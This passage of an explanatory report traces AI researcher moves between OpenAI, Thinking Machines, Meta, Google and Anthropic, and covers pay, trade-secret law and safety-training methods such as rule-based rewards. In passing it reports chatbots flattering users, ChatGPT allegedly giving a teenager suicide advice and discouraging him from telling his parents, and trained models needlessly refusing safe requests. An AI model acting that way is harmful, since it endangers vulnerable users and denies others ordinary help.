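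The move suggests that Zoph preferred research to running a business, or at least that Google valued him mainly as a researcher. He has not publicly said why he left OpenAI. He may have resigned to return to research, or he may have left for another reason and then taken the best offer he received.

### Metz at Meta, and Schoenholz

Metz joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs in the week of 24 August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). He was to report to Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. An anonymous X account with a good record on such moves first reported the news, and one unnamed source confirmed it to Fried. The article quotes neither Metz nor Meta and does not explain why he moved.

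No public statement, paper or model release from those seven months appears to credit Metz with a particular project at OpenAI. This is weak evidence that he did little, because OpenAI publishes few details of how it trains its models, and a researcher there can do important work without being named on a paper.

OpenAI hired Schoenholz in January, but whether he still works there is also uncertain. He has not publicly announced a new job, and there is no known report that he has left, but reporters might not have noticed a departure because he is less well known than the other two.

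Zoph, who was to manage Metz and Schoenholz, left in June, and his own manager, Simo, left in July. OpenAI has not said publicly who took over, or whether the two researchers still worked for Zoph once he ran the enterprise business. Zoph's departure might have made Metz, who had followed him from Thinking Machines, more willing to consider Meta's offer, but the two went to different companies.

### Whether OpenAI wanted the people or the damage

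A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo wanted to disrupt Murati's fundraising. Nothing in the article indicates that the researcher had discussed the hires with Simo or seen OpenAI's plans, so the suggestion is an informed guess about Simo's motives.

This is plausible. Murati was trying to raise up to $5 billion on the strength of her team, and OpenAI could make that harder by hiring a few of its members, even at very high pay. It would also get the researchers' work. But OpenAI had less to gain from hindering the fundraising than it might seem, because Thinking Machines was reportedly struggling to raise the money before anyone resigned, and its only product at the time, Tinker, did not compete with ChatGPT.

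OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to want these people. It had employed all three before and knew their work firsthand. Zoph's first exit had been a serious loss, since he left in September 2024 at the same time as Murati and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the three away from Meta. In January, Siegler noted reports that Zoph was also talking to Meta, which had already hired Tulloch from Thinking Machines.

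The hiring of Schoenholz is slight evidence that OpenAI wanted skills. Few investors would have recognised his name, and he was not an official co-founder, so hiring him added little to the damage to Thinking Machines. OpenAI more likely hired him for his abilities, or to bring back a group that already worked well together.

Zoph's job at OpenAI is harder to interpret. A company is unlikely to give one of its most important businesses to someone it hired only to hurt a competitor. But if OpenAI had mainly wanted his expertise in post-training, it could have returned him to research, as Google did seven months later. It may have valued him as a manager who understood the models. The memo came a week after the hiring announcement. Simo may have decided on the job after OpenAI recruited him, or OpenAI may have chosen it beforehand and she waited to announce the whole reorganisation at once.

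The later moves are weak evidence of what OpenAI intended in January. If it had wanted only to disrupt the fundraising, it would have had little reason to keep Zoph and Metz afterwards, but they could also have left for better offers or more suitable work even if OpenAI wanted their skills and tried to keep them. It isn't known whether OpenAI tried to persuade either man to stay.

Google's and Meta's decisions to hire the two men in August are slightly more informative, because by then the men no longer worked for Thinking Machines and hiring them could not embarrass Murati in front of investors. The decisions show that the men's skills were valuable enough to explain OpenAI's offers without any plan to harm her company. They do not rule out such a plan, since losing sought-after researchers would worry investors.

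OpenAI probably hired the three mainly for their abilities, and may have seen the trouble for Thinking Machines as a bonus. The evidence that it deliberately tried to disrupt the fundraising is one unnamed person's suggestion and the timing. But OpenAI got less from the hires than it must have hoped, because two of its largest competitors had recruited the two best-known of the three within eight months.

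## Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic

In November 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* relayed a Wired report that Andrea Vallone would leave OpenAI at the end of the year. On 15 January 2026, Sources reported that she had joined Anthropic. No published account connects her move with the events at Thinking Machines.

In three years at OpenAI, Vallone founded the model policy team and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. It is unclear who permanently took over the model policy team.

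If a company forbids its chatbot to encourage self-harm, model policy researchers have to decide what that means when a novelist wants a scene about a suicide, a student asks about suicide rates, or a user says they can't go on.

### Replies to people in distress

In Vallone's last year at OpenAI, the main problem was how a model should respond to a user who seems emotionally dependent on it or mentally unwell. Refusing to talk may leave a frightened person alone, but going along with a delusion may strengthen it.

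OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes sample replies. In one, ChatGPT responds to a user who believes passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It acknowledges that the user is scared, tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. In another, it responds to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. It thanks them, but says it is there to add to the good things people give them, "not replace them".

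Dependence is harder to recognise than a crisis, because a user who says they enjoy talking to ChatGPT may just be complimenting it. OpenAI tries to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Telling the two apart often depends on knowing what has happened over weeks, which a single message may not reveal.

Reducing the warmth that makes some users dependent also carried a commercial risk, because many others come back for it. Users protested in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for flattering them, with the less effusive GPT-5. Gizmodo, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer version was not connecting with users. He reportedly set a goal to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

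By then several families had sued over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, and the US Senate had held hearings. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT gave him practical advice about suicide and discouraged him from telling them about his thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, but after the parents sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

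### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published its account of this work on 27 October 2025, about a month before Vallone's planned exit became public. It described a five-step method in which staff define the possible harms, measure how often they occur, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model and the product, and then measure again. The definitions are detailed guides to what good and bad replies look like. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach.

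| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies passing an automated test, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

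The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million users, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). With that many users, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Gizmodo's figure of roughly three million people is the sum of these numbers, but OpenAI warned that some users appear in more than one group, so the true total could be well below that.

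False alarms make the estimates even less certain. Suppose that 700 of every million users are experiencing psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,700 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. A detector can also miss people who hide their distress.

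OpenAI reported relative improvements but did not publish the underlying rates in real use. A 65 percent reduction could mean that undesired replies fell from 20 to 7 percent of difficult conversations, or from 2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI's own guides also defined which replies counted as undesired, so the figures measure how well the model followed OpenAI's policy, and only indirectly whether users were better off.

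The automated tests show the largest gains but are the weakest evidence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), other language models graded the replies, and the company built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. That choice of cases ensured a low score for the August model, so it accounts for part of the improvement.

The clinicians' ratings are more convincing, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o. The other measures compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired ones. Any two clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people who called half of the replies undesirable at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so the clinicians shared a standard, but they still disagreed on about one reply in four.

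How well OpenAI's models perform in long conversations is disputed. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. According to Gizmodo, experts cited by the New York Times thought GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up on harmful patterns in long conversations. They may have been judging an earlier version.

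By the time it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch checks.

### Rule-based rewards

Vallone had worked on the training side of this problem before. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) described a way to train a model on a detailed policy without collecting much human feedback. Vallone co-wrote it with nine others, including John Schulman and Lilian Weng, who later co-founded Thinking Machines.

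The usual method was to have people rate a model's replies and then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. This can go wrong if the raters' instructions are incomplete. In one of the experiments, some raters favoured replies to suicidal users that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. In another, the raters' data contained too few examples of needless refusals rated low, and the resulting model refused every safe request in the test. Fixing such mistakes often requires collecting new ratings.

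With rule-based rewards, researchers first break the policy into simple true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". Mu and colleagues used 21 of them. Rules then specify which combinations are good or bad for each kind of request. An apology followed by a refusal is ideal if someone asks for malware, but a failure if someone asks how to steal a base in baseball. The model trained on human ratings did refuse the baseball question.

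Next, a language model grades each statement. It reads the conversation and the reply and answers yes or no, and its probability of answering yes becomes the statement's score. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 44 percent for the smallest.

The scores then go into a weighted sum, which is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

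total reward = helpfulness score + (w₁ × score₁) + (w₂ × score₂) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on determine how much each score counts. The sum includes scores for the individual statements and for five overall classes of reply, from "ideal" to "disallowed". In one variant, the researchers set the class weights by hand, giving 1 to an ideal reply, 1/3 to an acceptable reply with stylistic flaws, and −1 to a reply with disallowed content.

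These weights make it possible to work through an example. A user asks for a way to end their life. Under the paper's sample policy, the reply should express sympathy, gently encourage the person to get professional help and decline to provide a method. It should preferably not list specific resources such as phone numbers. Suppose the grader is certain which class each of three replies belongs to, and that the helpfulness scores, which are invented here, reward giving the user what they asked for:

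| Reply | Helpfulness score | Rule-based score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises and encourages professional help | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Does the same, but lists a US hotline | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Provides a method | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The dangerous reply would score highest on helpfulness alone, but it scores lowest with the rules added. Reinforcement learning then uses these total scores as rewards, over thousands of such prompts.

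In the main version of the method, a computer finds the weights by comparing pairs of replies whose correct order is known from the rules. It tries to make the better reply beat the worse one by at least 1 point, and the penalty for each pair is:

penalty = max(0, 1 + total for worse reply − total for better reply)

For the first two replies in the table, the penalty is 1 + 0.83 − 1.20 = 0.63. Their scores differ by only 0.37, so the procedure would adjust the weights to widen the gap. Weights found this way generally led to fewer needless refusals than weights set by hand.

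In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the largest model trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3 percent of its replies and needless refusals in 97.0 percent of cases. The model trained on human safety ratings produced no unsafe content but avoided needless refusals in only 84.7 percent of cases. The new method therefore traded a little safety for far fewer needless refusals. A company might reasonably prefer the opposite for suicidal users, for whom one dangerous reply can matter more than many unnecessary refusals.

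The method also did worst on the kind of reply that Vallone's later work needed. With the default settings, its sympathetic refusals to self-harm requests were poor in style, and the researchers had to increase the share of such prompts in training to improve them. They also warned that the method is harder to apply to more subjective tasks than to behaviour that is easy to break into explicit rules. For example, it is harder to check whether a user has come to depend on a chatbot than whether a reply contains an apology.

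However, a company using rule-based rewards can change its policy without collecting thousands of new human ratings. Under the 2024 rules, a reply to a suicidal user scored lower if it included a list of resources. By October 2025, OpenAI was training its models to direct such users to crisis helplines, and its sample reply about the aircraft gives a number for people in the United States. The 2024 policy was a simplified example, so OpenAI's real rules may already have been different. But a change like this would involve rewriting a rule, refitting the weights, which takes a few minutes on a laptop, and training the model again.

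### Later methods

OpenAI soon trained its models to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. It used the method for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) lists Vallone in its references as a co-author of the paper that introduced the method.

Vallone also co-wrote a paper on its successor, safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argued that earlier training had focused too much on whether the user seemed malicious. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording. Safe-completion training judges the reply instead, and multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

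reward = helpfulness × safety

Rule-based rewards add the scores, so a very high helpfulness score could in principle outweigh a safety violation. Multiplying them gives a seriously unsafe reply a score of zero, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. That suits conversations with distressed users, who may need something different from what they ask for. However, more than half of Yuan and colleagues' roughly 9,000 test prompts concerned wrongdoing, so their results are mainly evidence about how the method handles crime and dangerous knowledge.

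Other researchers have extended grading replies against a list of criteria, now usually called a rubric, well beyond safety. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) groups rule-based rewards with other rubrics of yes-or-no items, including HealthBench, a medical test. Newer rubrics also cover the steps of a model's reasoning, and some models generate their own criteria as they train. All of these methods still rely on the grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a "strong dependency" on the grader's quality, although its main argument is that training can tolerate some wrong grades.

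### The job at Anthropic

Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team and reports to Jan Leike, according to The Decoder. Leike led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, when he left and publicly criticised the company for putting products ahead of safety. Sources quoted what appears to be Vallone's own description of the new work, "alignment and fine-tuning to shape Claude's behavior in novel contexts".

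Vallone's new job is close to her previous one, since both involve deciding how a model should behave and training it to do so. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the team develops training methods and data to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, and works on the ideal character for it. Anthropic's advertisement for its fine-tuning group, published before Vallone arrived, mentions better moral reasoning, honesty and good character.

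The bigger change may be in approach. In their 2024 paper, Mu, Vallone and their colleagues criticised Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, because general guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left too much to the model's discretion. They wanted detailed rules, but nobody can write those for situations they haven't foreseen, which are the "novel contexts" in the description of Vallone's new job. In research published in 2026, Anthropic reported training Claude on good answers to difficult questions, varied reinforcement learning tasks, and documents that reflect its constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Each of the three reduced misbehaviour in tests unlike the training. It is unclear whether Vallone worked on this research.

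### Whether OpenAI was losing its safety staff

Vallone's move fits a familiar story of safety researchers giving up on OpenAI and going to Anthropic, as Leike had done. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained there. He thought those who had left had given up individually rather than in a coordinated way. His estimate covered a different kind of safety work from Vallone's, which dealt with harm to people already using ChatGPT.

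In an article that The Irish Times reprinted in February 2026, the Financial Times instead listed Vallone with Jerry Tworek and the economist Tom Cunningham as people who had left over OpenAI's decision to put ChatGPT ahead of long-term research. The article drew on ten current and former employees. Some described researchers outside the main language-model work who could not get enough computing power, and people close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff.

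That explanation fits Tworek much better than Vallone, who worked on how ChatGPT itself responded to users. The article does not report that OpenAI denied Vallone computing power or staff. Two unnamed people familiar with the exit said Vallone had been given the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. They may have meant that nobody knew how to do this, or that it conflicted with OpenAI's desire for people to use ChatGPT more. The pressure for growth that Gizmodo described makes the second reading plausible, but it is still a guess.

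Vallone did not respond to the Financial Times, and the published description of her new job contains no criticism of OpenAI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the article's account of the company's priorities and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment. He addressed the complaints about exploratory research but not the claim about Vallone's mission.

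In early February 2026, OpenAI in turn hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. The post had attracted attention for its unusually high pay. The appointment shows that OpenAI was willing to spend heavily on safety and could recruit from the company best known for it. Preparedness deals with severe risks from increasingly powerful models, so Scandinaro did not replace Vallone, who had worked on how chatbots talk to lonely users.

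Later departures make the loss look more serious. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems and one of Vallone's co-authors on rule-based rewards, told staff in July that he was leaving, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also listed among the departures Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam, another co-author. At least five of the ten people who wrote the 2024 paper, including Schulman and Weng, had left OpenAI by mid-August 2026, though Weng has since reportedly returned.

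OpenAI kept some of the expertise. Saachi Jain, who became interim head of safety systems, was a co-author of Vallone's on the papers about deliberative alignment and safe-completion training. Mia Glaese, who took charge of the safety teams in the same reorganisation, also co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper. Chen told Wired that OpenAI wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

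Vallone's move was a loss for OpenAI, and by August it was one of many. Her leaving is weak evidence that OpenAI was abandoning the work, because the company kept people who knew the methods and had added the new mental health tests to its routine checks. No recent public count of its safety staff shows whether hiring made up for the departures.

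## What the moves have in common and where they differ

Most of the people who moved between these companies gave no public reason. The table lists their moves and, for comparison, those of Daniel Gross, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper. Gross was chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

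| Person | Date | Move | Reason the person gave | Reason others reported or suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Gross | Mid-2025 | Safe Superintelligence to Meta | None known | Meta's recruiting for its superintelligence work |
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Thinking Machines to Meta | "Personal reasons", according to the company | Very high pay, though Meta disputed the reported figure |
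| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | Thinking Machines to OpenAI | None for wanting to leave. He says the company fired him only after learning he would go, and denies that conduct or performance was the reason | A dispute with Murati over his authority and the company's direction; pay. Murati reportedly told staff she fired him over conduct and performance |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | Thinking Machines to OpenAI | None known | The company's direction; pay |
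| Sam Schoenholz | January 2026 | Thinking Machines to OpenAI | None known | The company's direction; pay |
| Andrea Vallone | January 2026 | OpenAI to Anthropic | None known for leaving | An "impossible" mission to protect users attached to ChatGPT |
| Noam Shazeer | June 2026 | Google to OpenAI | None known | Bureaucracy at Google; shares in a company about to list |
| John Jumper | June 2026 | Google to Anthropic | None known | Better prospects for scientific work |
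| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | Thinking Machines to OpenAI (reported) | The role's effect on her health; she wanted a more focused job | None beyond her own |

Weng is the only one of the nine known to have publicly given a specific reason for leaving. Most of the last column comes from unnamed people or journalists' guesses. Zoph and Metz moved again in August 2026, to Google and Meta, and did not publicly explain those moves either.

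Five of the six people in the main group went to a company where they had worked before. Tulloch returned to Meta, and Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and (reportedly) Weng returned to OpenAI. Vallone is the exception, but now reports to Jan Leike, another former OpenAI employee. A former employer already knows what a person can do, and the person knows what working there is like, so both take less risk. This helps explain where people went and how quickly they could move, but not why they wanted to leave. Outside the main group, Gross, Shazeer and Jumper joined companies that were new to them.

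### Pay

A hypothetical example shows when a researcher would do better to leave a neolab. All the numbers are invented. The researcher holds 0.2 percent of the company, which will be worth $50 billion in five years if it succeeds. Later funding rounds will shrink the stake by a fifth, to 0.16 percent, so it would then be worth $80 million. If money loses 10 percent of its value for each year of waiting, that is worth about $50 million today:

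$80 million ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ $50 million

If the company fails, the researcher gets nothing, because the investors have first claim on whatever is left. Meanwhile, a listed company offers $25 million in shares that the researcher can sell within months.

| Chance that the neolab succeeds | Average value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | $25 million |
| 25% | $12.5 million | $25 million |
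| 50% | $25 million | $25 million |
| 75% | $37.5 million | $25 million |

On average, staying pays better only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. But most people would prefer a certain $25 million to an even chance of $50 million or nothing. Suppose the researcher has $5 million in savings and cares equally about each doubling of wealth. Leaving would multiply that wealth by 6, and staying would multiply it by 11 if the company succeeded. The researcher should then stay only if the chance of success is above log 6 ÷ log 11, or about 75 percent.

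For a co-founder with ten times an ordinary researcher's stake, success would be worth $500 million today. If the co-founder simply weighs that payoff by its probability, a $25 million offer would be tempting only if the chance of success was below 5 percent. At an even chance, a rival would have to offer $250 million. Rivals can therefore recruit a neolab's ordinary researchers fairly cheaply, but they need a far larger offer to win over a co-founder who still believes in the company.

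Tulloch's move fits this best, because the offers reporters described were on that scale. Pay could also explain why Metz and Schoenholz left, and a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mostly about money. But neither man's offer is public. OpenAI's shares were also harder to sell than Meta's at the time, although Kahn and Goldman noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about listing within a year or two.

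Money is a weaker explanation for the two departures from Google. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, in a deal that brought him back. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026) writes that Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times and did not think money was Jumper's main motive, though that is only an impression. Both men could still gain a great deal if their new employers' shares rose after listing.

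Upcoming share listings also complicate the explanation based on pay. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer more upside than companies that were already public. Researchers might therefore leave a neolab for Meta because Meta's shares are easy to sell, or leave Google for OpenAI because OpenAI's shares aren't on the market yet. Unless the actual amounts are known, pay can explain almost any move.

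There is no public evidence about pay in Vallone's or Weng's case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match Meta's salary offers, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. By July 2026, however, a source told Axios that Amodei was worried about recruits joining for the money instead of the mission. Axios also found that some researchers wanted to secure high pay soon because they feared AI would automate much of their work and weaken their bargaining power.

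### Computing power

Everyone in the table who left a neolab went to a company with far more processors. But a researcher's experience depends on how many they can use. Suppose a neolab has 10,000 processors for 100 researchers, or 100 each. A large company has 200,000 but reserves only a tenth of them for research, shared among 3,000 people, or about 7 each. The large company is more attractive mainly to someone who wants to join a very large training run, which needs tens of thousands of processors at once.

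None of the nine is known to have cited computing power as a reason for moving, and it doesn't explain several of the moves well. Shazeer and Jumper left Google, which makes its own AI chips. Zoph took a job running OpenAI's business sales, where he had less need for research computing. Weng left Thinking Machines four months after it arranged for a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, although deliveries would not start until 2027.

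Jerry Tworek, who is not in the table, made the clearest complaint about computing power. He reportedly couldn't get enough of it for his research at OpenAI. Access to processors probably affects where researchers choose to work, as researchers told Axios, but it doesn't explain why these particular people left.

### Product direction

Disagreement over what to build better explains several of the moves, but the complaints differed between companies. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz reportedly thought Thinking Machines was too slow to release products. At Google DeepMind, some researchers thought the company had become too focused on products. One former engineer told Nolan (*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026) that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

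Jumper's move fits this well. Kahn writes that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind, while Amodei had said that Anthropic would do more in biology. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the main AlphaFold paper's authors within a year, many of them to Gemini projects. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic.

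Shazeer had the opposite complaint when he first left Google, after it hesitated to release the chatbot he had helped build. Current and former employees told Kahn that Google was still bureaucratic and averse to risk. That could explain why he left again, although he knew what the company was like when he chose to return in 2024.

Vallone's case fits only if the "impossible" mission meant a conflict between protecting users and increasing their use of ChatGPT, which is uncertain. No one has reported that Tulloch or Gross disagreed with their companies about products, and Weng gave a different reason.

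Zoph's later career is also hard to explain this way. He reportedly thought Thinking Machines released too little, and he left for a job close to customers, but he then returned to research at Google. Either his preferences changed or product direction was only part of why he left.

### Personal conflict

Only Zoph's departure has a reported personal conflict behind it. His dispute with Murati helps explain why he left so abruptly, but OpenAI was already arranging to hire him.

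Metz and Schoenholz may have shared Zoph's frustrations, or they may simply have wanted to keep working with him. Axios points out that one or two important hires can attract others, and that a major departure can lead to more. Adler and Pritzel's moves after Jumper's fit the same pattern, and there was no known quarrel. Weng stayed at Thinking Machines for six months after Zoph left, and no one has reported a conflict between her and Murati.

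These explanations can also work together. Someone who is unhappy at work is more likely to talk to recruiters, and a very good offer can then turn mild dissatisfaction into a resignation. One friend of that person may tell a reporter about the money, while another may talk about the products.

### Non-compete clauses and trade secrets

A researcher in California can act on any of these reasons almost immediately. Under section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a contract is void to the extent that it stops someone from practising a lawful profession or business. The rule dates from 1872, and since January 2024 it has applied no matter where the employee signed the contract. California has also made it unlawful for employers to include such a clause.

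The exceptions are mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Someone who buys a restaurant, for example, can require the seller not to open another one across the street. If Meta had bought Thinking Machines, it could have required the co-founders who sold their shares not to compete with it, but Murati could not require this of co-founders who simply wanted to leave.

Other places give employers more power. English courts, for example, will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using "strict noncompetes" and high pay to keep researchers.

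In California, an employer's main protection is trade-secret law. Apple is suing OpenAI under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Under the act, a court can order a defendant to stop using a secret and award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. But the court can't stop a person from taking a job under the act, and it can put conditions on the job only if there is evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret, beyond the fact that they know it.

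This rule matters a great deal in AI research because researchers can use much of what they know without leaving evidence. Someone who has seen a training method fail will avoid it at the next company without copying a file or telling anyone why. A former employer might own that knowledge in principle but would have great difficulty proving that anyone had used it.

The courts have also given companies room to ask candidates about their experience. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026, finding that xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time. xAI amended its complaint in March with new claims about OpenAI's hiring process, but Lin dismissed it again in June, calling the practices it described "routine". She reasoned that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they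 inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Besides its claim about prototypes at job interviews, Apple alleges in its July 2026 suit that OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, used Apple's confidential codenames when recruiting, as Fortune (2026) reported. A candidate can answer "What did you work on?" in general terms, but a question that uses the codename of an unreleased device is harder to answer without disclosing something secret.

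OpenAI and Tan deny taking trade secrets. OpenAI argues that Apple is treating "ordinary job interviews" as theft, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The argument resembles the one that succeeded against xAI, but Apple's allegations are much more specific than xAI's were.

No court has decided whether OpenAI took any secrets. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to order OpenAI to stop using Apple's information. He also called Apple's request to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". On 16 October, he approved an agreement between the two sides in which the defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and to give Apple's expert copies of devices and accounts that contained it. This made the requested order unnecessary, according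 to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

*OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report in which Apple has since said that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". That is misleading because the judge approved a promise that OpenAI had agreed to make, which doesn't establish that OpenAI was using the information. In mid-October, Davila was considering OpenAI's request to dismiss the case, and no ruling is known. He has set the trial for 19 July 2027, according to *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026).

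OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It accused Apple of obtaining OpenAI's secrets through an employee who spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). Apple denied using the employee to get confidential information and called the claims an attempt to distract from its own suit.

The countersuit also challenges how Apple treats people who leave. OpenAI says Apple encourages employees to use personal devices and accounts for work, then makes it hard for them to separate their own files from the company's when they leave. OpenAI argues that Apple "can accuse virtually any departing employee" of theft as a result, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). If that is true, Apple could discourage people from leaving even without a non-compete clause.

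If Apple wins, AI companies will probably be more careful about what they ask candidates to discuss or bring to interviews. They could still hire from each other, as OpenAI says it has done with 400 people from Apple.

### How common such moves are

The moves of nine well-known people can't show whether researchers in general are changing employers more often. The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that shared its analysis with Nolan. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers and executives, so its figures may not cover people like Zoph, who was a chief technology officer, or Vallone, who led a team. The figures may also miss people with little public information about their work.

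| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not published |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has weakened. But these ratios depend on how fast a company hires as well as how many people leave. If two companies each lose 10 percent of their staff in a year, and one hires the equivalent of 150 percent of its staff while the other hires 30 percent, their ratios will be 15 and 3.

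The growth figures make it possible to estimate the departures themselves:

departures per 100 staff = yearly growth in percent ÷ (arrivals per departure − 1)

This gives about 7 departures a year for every 100 people at Anthropic at the start of the year (152 ÷ 21), and about 21 at OpenAI (97 ÷ 4.7). Both are rough estimates, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 only. But they suggest that Anthropic kept a larger share of its researchers than OpenAI did, and wasn't just hiring faster.

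Zeki also found that 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three rivals, with 25 percent going to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. This is the best evidence that moves like Jumper's are part of a general pattern, at least at DeepMind.

DeepMind probably gained specialists in language and multimodal models, although the article reports a net loss. The reported loss is based on their shares of leavers (19.2 percent) and joiners (15.6 percent). But if two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff may still have fallen.

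The AlphaFold team has also lost some very prominent people, but at close to a normal rate. The article describes the losses as heavy because 13 of the 29 authors it counts on the 2021 paper have left, which is about 11 percent a year. The venture firm SignalFire (2026) puts yearly attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9 percent.

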